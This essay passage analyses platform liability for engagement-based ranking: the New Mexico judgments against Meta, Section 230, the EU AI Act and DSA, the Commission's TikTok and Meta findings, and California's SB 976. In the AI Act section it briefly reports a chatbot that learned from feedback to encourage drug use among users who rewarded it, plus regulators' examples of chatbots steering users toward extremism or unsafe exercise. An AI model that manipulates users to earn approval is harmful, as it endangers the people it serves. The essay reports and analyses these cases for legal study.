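The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found against Meta on the deception claim in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The state could win this claim by showing what Meta knew and failed to disclose, without tracing how its ranking had affected any particular child.

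Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the state's claim that the platforms were a public nuisance, which is a harm to the whole community, such as pollution. On 6 August 2026, New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ruled for the state in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a five-year fund, on top of the jury's penalty. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*, $420 million of the fund is for treatment and $90 million is for screening and assessment.

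The court found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. An internal report had described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like" as early as 2018, and a research presentation in June 2023 stated that engagement played an especially large part in ranking for teenagers. Arvind Narayanan, who testified for the state, told the court that Meta could instead ask users more often what they value and measure that value over longer periods. None of this evidence shows that Meta wanted teenagers to become depressed, and the state did not need to prove that it did.

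The state relied partly on Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, to show causation. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Among children who had at least one concern, the share was 21%. Ward used a survey and adjusted for other influences that it recorded. This method is weaker evidence of causation than random assignment, because unhappy children may use social media more for reasons that the survey did not record. Meta's expert criticised the analysis, but the court found his own presentation of the data incomplete.

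The 21% figure shows why suing can be easier for a state than for a child. Civil plaintiffs normally have to prove that their account is more likely than not to be true. Going by Ward's figures alone, there is only about a one-in-five chance that social media caused a particular child's mental health concern, so the child would need further evidence, such as medical records. The state could sue over all the concerns caused by social media without identifying the children affected. Biedscheid also reduced the payment to reflect Meta's share of the market, since TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube and others had contributed to the harm.

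The judge granted none of the state's requests about recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay. PPC Land reports that he found the algorithm proposals "vague and aspirational" and thought they would interfere too much with Meta's business. He also thought that orders to change the ranking would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, because they would directly alter how Meta displays content. The whole industry uses infinite scroll and autoplay, and he considered regulating them a job for legislatures and agencies.

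The order does change other parts of the product for under-18 accounts in New Mexico. Meta must stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts by default, and limit combined use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month. But PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the company will appeal. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period can pause during the appeal, so the order may not take full effect for a long time.

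Biedscheid rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state's claim was about design, not what users had posted. But he declined to order a new ranking, partly because the same statute would probably forbid it. Meta can therefore owe money for harm that its engagement ranking helped cause and still be free to rank posts the same way.

### Whether design can be separated from content

Critics of these lawsuits argue that claims about design are really claims about content. Whether infinite scroll contributes to a teenager's eating disorder, they say, depends largely on what the posts contain. Fear of liability may also lead companies to remove lawful and useful posts, like the accurate health videos in the tea example. Reason's *A jury hit Meta with a $375 million verdict* (2026) warns that the New Mexico verdict gives authorities a new way to punish platforms for their users' speech.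 CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, made a related argument to the New York court, that a ranking based on users' behaviour deserves as much protection as any other.

One way to test the critics' claim is to imagine the same feature with different posts. A notification at 2 a.m. disrupts a child's sleep whether it concerns a football score or a diet, so an order to stop notifications at night has little to do with content. The role of content is less clear for body dysmorphia. The Los Angeles plaintiff might have suffered less if the same compulsive scrolling had shown her landscapes, and to that extent the critics have a point about the verdict in her favour. In the Buffalo case, changing the posts would remove the alleged cause entirely.

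The critics' argument is therefore strongest when the harm is a belief, because what a person comes to believe depends on what the posts say. It is also strong against an order to change the ranking, because a judge would find it hard to tell Meta to stop spreading hostility without deciding which posts are hostile. A judge can tell Meta to send fewer notifications without judging any post.

### Harm that passes through a belief

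Proximate cause and Section 230 are separate obstacles, and a plaintiff can overcome one without overcoming the other. If a viewer in the tea example stopped taking blood pressure tablets and had a stroke, the limit in the New York footnote would matter less, because the viewer is a user who was harmed directly. A stroke is also a foreseeable result of false advice to stop taking the tablets. But the advice came from the person who made the video. The viewer could argue under the Third Circuit's reasoning that recommending the video was the service's own conduct, but under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning Section 230 would probably end the case, even if the viewer had a copy of the analyst's report.

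A person's own choice does not always break the causal chain. In 1975, California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable after two teenagers who were racing to find a disc jockey and win a prize forced another driver off the road and killed him. But the station had broadcast the contest itself, and reckless driving was an obvious result of inviting young listeners to race. On a feed, other people write the posts, and the user may spend months reading, talking to friends and searching for more before acting.

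It is also hard to show that a feed caused a particular person's belief. People's own reports are unreliable, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and experiments can establish an average effect without identifying who was affected. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching on X's ranking led five or six more people in a hundred to call the Trump investigations unacceptable, but nobody could tell which of the people with that view held it because of the ranking. Those affected would also struggle to identify a loss, since holding a different political opinion is not an injury.

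Public nuisance is the theory that deals best with harm spread over many people. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares Meta's position to that of polluting factories and makers of lead paint, which can be liable for contributing to a problem with several causes. A state could in principle argue that engagement ranking has polluted public debate. It would then have to prove how much of the hostility came from the ranking, when affective polarisation was rising long before ranked feeds existed. A remedy would also be hard to find, because New Mexico could estimate the cost of treatment for depressed teenagers, but no comparable service exists for a public that has become angrier. And if the harm were a shift in opinion, an elected attorney general would be asking a court to treat some voters' political views as a public harm.

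Private citizens have even less chance. Federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, and do not hear complaints shared by the general public. A voter who has never used Facebook may be right that politicians have become nastier because nasty posts do well there, but everyone else in the country has the same complaint. The Polish party that blamed the 2018 ranking change for its turn to negative posts could point to an effect on itself, but it would have to explain to a court why it wrote those posts.

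## Laws that regulate effects instead of intent

A legislature can act against a harm without finding a plaintiff who suffered it or proving that anyone intended it. The European Union has banned some manipulative software regardless of what its makers intended, and has ordered the largest platforms to look for harm their systems might cause. California has restricted personalised feeds for children without requiring proof that any particular feed is harmful.

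### A ban on "the objective, or the effect"

The bans in the EU's 2024 AI Act took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that infers how to produce recommendations, so it covers a ranking model that learns from users' behaviour.

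Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulation by an AI system only if it meets four conditions at once:

1. A company puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
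4. That behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" remove the need to prove a motive, but "purposefully" seems to bring it back. In its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission takes the ban to cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. It says a system might learn to do this from examples in its training data, or because manipulating people gets better feedback. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned from feedback to encourage drug use among the 2% of users who rewarded it.

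The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate measures against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Whether the exception applies therefore depends partly on whether the company took precautions, much as in negligence law. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "purposefully" more strictly. The Commission itself says that regulators should read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

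### Whether an ordinary feed could break the ban

Any platform that runs a ranked feed meets the first condition, but the second is harder to apply. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that undermine people's free choice, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. A feed that keeps people scrolling after they would like to stop, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, arguably does this. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, as with Klenk's Marianne, who knows that the posts in her feed are provoking her.

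However, the Commission classes personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if they rest on "transparent algorithms and user preferences and controls". Most platforms publish some explanation of their ranking and offer some settings, so they could claim to meet this condition. Whether their feeds follow users' preferences is disputed.

The third condition is met only if a change of opinion leads to a decision. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the clearest decision that X's ranking affected was whom people followed. Regulators need only a plausible causal link, and they normally consider the effect on an average member of the affected group, so they would not have to identify which individuals the ranking had influenced. An experiment that measures an average effect would therefore be more useful to them than to a plaintiff in an American court.

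The fourth condition excludes most political effects. The main types of harm the Commission lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. It says wider harm to society may compound these in some cases, but it does not list that as a separate type. Becoming slightly more conservative, or slightly colder towards the other party, does not fit any of the four.

Promoting extremism could meet the harm condition, since the Commission's examples of harm include a chatbot that promotes terrorist content or encourages violence against minorities. A companion ban in Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. For that ban, the Commission gives the example of a chatbot that identifies discontented migrants and pushes them towards extremist views. A recommender that learned to do the same with videos might also break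 the law.

The herbal tea videos come closer to breaking the ban than an ordinary political feed does, because viewers who stop taking their blood pressure tablets have made a decision that could lead to a stroke, which is a significant harm. In the Commission's most similar example, a company builds a chatbot to promote healthy living, but the chatbot encourages some users to exercise without rest or water. The company breaks the law if it took no suitable precautions, even though it wanted its users to be healthy.

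The chatbot writes its own advice, whereas other people made the tea videos, so a regulator would have to treat recommending a deceptive video as a deceptive technique. The Commission's definition could allow this because it covers "presenting" false information, but this reading stretches a ban that is supposed to be narrow.

### A duty to look for harm

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more useful against feeds because it applies even when there is no manipulation. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health and mental well-being. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate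 and effective measures, which can include changing the ranking. Independent auditors check their compliance each year.

A platform breaks these rules by failing to assess or reduce a risk, so the Commission does not have to identify a victim or a motive. A voter who has never used Facebook cannot sue it over politicians becoming nastier, but Facebook should consider in its risk assessment whether its ranking contributes to that.

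The DSA also discourages companies from staying ignorant of their systems' effects. In an American lawsuit, an internal study can become the plaintiff's best evidence, so companies have a reason not to commission one. Under the DSA, failing to study a serious risk is a breach. If the video service in the tea example were large enough, it would have had to look for such effects before June, and could not have ignored its analyst's report until September.

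The main weakness is that each platform assesses itself. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok acknowledges in it that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that watching many similar videos may harm their well-being even if every video complies with the rules. But it assesses this risk together with others, such as spending too long on the app and comparing oneself with other people. The whole category gets one set of ratings:

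| | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-high |
| Probability | Likely |
| Risk before safeguards | Medium-high |
| Risk after safeguards | Medium |

The ratings do not separate the recommender's contribution from everything else, or the risk to children from the risk to adults. Isola also found little about what happens after someone watches a first sad video, such as how often similar ones follow and whether they become more extreme.

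TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos, but the company does not state how much repetition they allow. It supports its lower risk rating after safeguards by citing the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the models deal with videos TikTok permits, so removals cannot show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme. TikTok could test this directly by switching the models off for a small random group of users and comparing how often they and other users see long runs of similar videos, although that would expose some users to more of the risk.

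Effects on civic discourse would be harder to assess, even for a platform that tried. Stray and colleagues' rankings slightly reduced affective polarisation, but somebody would still have to decide whether going without that improvement counts as a risk the platform must reduce. Such experiments also miss effects on the whole network. If the Commission told a platform to reduce political hostility, a government body would be influencing which political posts people see.

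### The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. Almost two years later, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) set out the Commission's first objections to the app's design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time reminders. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

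Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission made a similar finding about Meta in July 2026. On 6 November, the Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, but it does not accuse anyone at TikTok of wanting to make users sad.

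Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They also said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly.

In mid-November 2026, these findings were still preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before deciding. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

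Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that real reform needs binding rules on design. The TikTok case supports this, since the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view on rabbit holes. A fixed rule against infinite scroll, for example, would be quicker to enforce. But to write such a rule, legislators would have to know in advance which features cause harm, whereas a duty to assess risks can also cover features not yet invented.

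All these findings concern people's well-being, like the American lawsuits that have succeeded so far, and none is about civic discourse.

### Meta's liability for fake advertisements

The DSA also keeps an older rule that platforms are not liable for illegal content posted by others if they do not know about it and remove it quickly once they learn of it. This matters for unintended effects because a ranking system usually promotes posts that nobody at the company has read.

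On 17 September 2026, a regional court in Frankfurt held Meta liable for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that it had not written. Unknown people had used a financial website's logo and pictures of its founder to promote apparently fraudulent investments. According to Anadolu Agency's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu*, the court ordered Meta to stop the advertisements, pay damages and disclose what it had earned from them. The court found that the advertisements violated the website's and the founder's personality rights, which in German law protect a name, image and reputation. The ruling is not yet final (Nicolas, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*).

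Johnson (2026) reports in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* that the court based Meta's liability on its control over the advertisements through its algorithms and advertising practices. The judges relied on an earlier European ruling that a platform can lose its protection from liability if its algorithms determine which content people see and in what order. Johnson, who works for a technology policy think tank, objects that algorithms rank content automatically, so ranking an advertisement does not mean knowing what is in it. If courts treat the two as the same, platforms will have to know about every illegal item they show. Johnson expects platforms to respond by using algorithms less, which would hurt small businesses that rely on targeted advertising without deterring fraudsters.

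Johnson's objection is weaker in this case. The website said it had reported about 260 such advertisements in August 2024 alone, and that Meta took as long as 62 days to remove them. Meta could hardly claim it didn't know about those. Because it sells the advertising space, it can also check each advertisement before accepting payment. The objection is much stronger for ordinary posts, because every ranked feed determines what people see and in what order, and no company could read every post first.

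Even if higher courts extended the ruling to ordinary posts, it would not make platforms liable for changing opinions. The ruling removes a defence against liability for illegal content, such as fraud or defamation. Angry posts about an election are usually legal, and so is a feed that shows many of them.

### A feed as a mirror

In the United States, the First Amendment also limits legislators' power to restrict speech. California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bars platforms from giving minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day on such feeds. By 2027, platforms must assess whether each user is a minor. The law defines the feeds it restricts by the data they use, so the state does not have to prove what a particular feed does to children or what the company intended.

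Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The majority treated a platform's decisions about which posts to allow as protected expression, much like a newspaper's editorial decisions. But it said in a footnote that it was not addressing feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

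Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised that question in a separate opinion. She asked about an algorithm that simply shows each user "whatever the algorithm thinks the user will like". She also asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a company tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and the tool decides what is hateful. She did not answer either question.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his description of a personalised feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a company that bans posts about self-harm is making a value judgement. But a platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, not because its board thinks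 cats are good.

The comparison with a mirror is only partly accurate. According to the documentation that Epstein and colleagues cite, Twitter's 2023 formula counted a reply the same as 27 likes. By August 2026, X counted a reply the same as ten likes. A user whose interests had not changed could therefore get a different feed because the company had changed the formula. Milli and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking selected political posts that users said they did not want. Davila could accept both points, though, because a company that chooses weights to keep people scrolling is still not expressing a view about the posts.

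### Whether the method of choosing matters

The companies' appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit in September 2026. MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026) reports that a group of law professors, including the dean of Berkeley's law school, supported the companies. The professors argue that the First Amendment protects judgements about "whether individual messages fit together in a specific compilation". On this view, compiling speech is protected regardless of the method used.

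A newspaper could use a formula to fill its front page with whatever its readers clicked on most the day before. The editor may have no opinion about the stories, but few people would conclude that the state could therefore limit how long anyone reads the page. Mike Masnick makes a similar complaint in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026). He thinks Davila was wrong to protect decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it, and notes that courts have struck down attempts to restrict children's access to video games.

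This is a strong argument, partly because it holds even if the company's ranking is not speech. The posts in a feed are their authors' speech. Authors want to reach readers, and readers have an interest in finding the posts. A law that makes a cardiologist's lecture harder to find affects both the cardiologist and the people looking for it.

California could still win if the appeal judges accept the argument. Courts are more lenient towards laws that apply regardless of what the speech says, and SB 976 restricts personalisation whatever the posts are about. Minors can also still follow accounts and search for videos. The one-hour limit may be harder to defend than the restriction on personalisation, because it directly limits how much lawful speech a child receives.

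### Owning the ranking or disowning it

A company that wants to avoid both regulation and liability has to decide how to describe its ranking system, and each description helps it in some disputes but hurts it in others.

| The company's position | Where it helps | Where it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking only predicts what users will react to | The Supreme Court did not hold platforms liable for aiding terrorists through "agnostic" algorithms | Davila found no message for the First Amendment to protect |
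| The ranking is our editorial judgement | *Moody* protects editorial choices | The Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them |

The companies can reply that a publisher under Section 230 can also exercise editorial judgement, and New York's intermediate appeal court accepted both the Section 230 and First Amendment defences in the Buffalo cases.

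A platform that claims its ranking as speech also takes on less legal risk than it may seem to, at least for effects on opinion. A newspaper is responsible for its front page, but readers cannot sue it for making them more conservative. A platform that accepted the same responsibility would mainly risk liability for content that is unlawful in itself, such as defamation. Moral responsibility would be harder to avoid, because a company that tells a court its feed expresses its own judgement cannot easily tell the public that an angry feed merely reflects its users.

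Under Davila's distinction, the First Amendment could also give more protection to deliberate political influence than to the same influence produced by accident. A platform that demotes hostile posts because it thinks hostility is bad has made a value judgement, so its feed would have a better claim to protection than one that ranks purely by predicted clicks. That may encourage companies to take responsibility for what they promote. But an owner who promotes one party's posts has also made a value judgement, and would have at least as good a claim.
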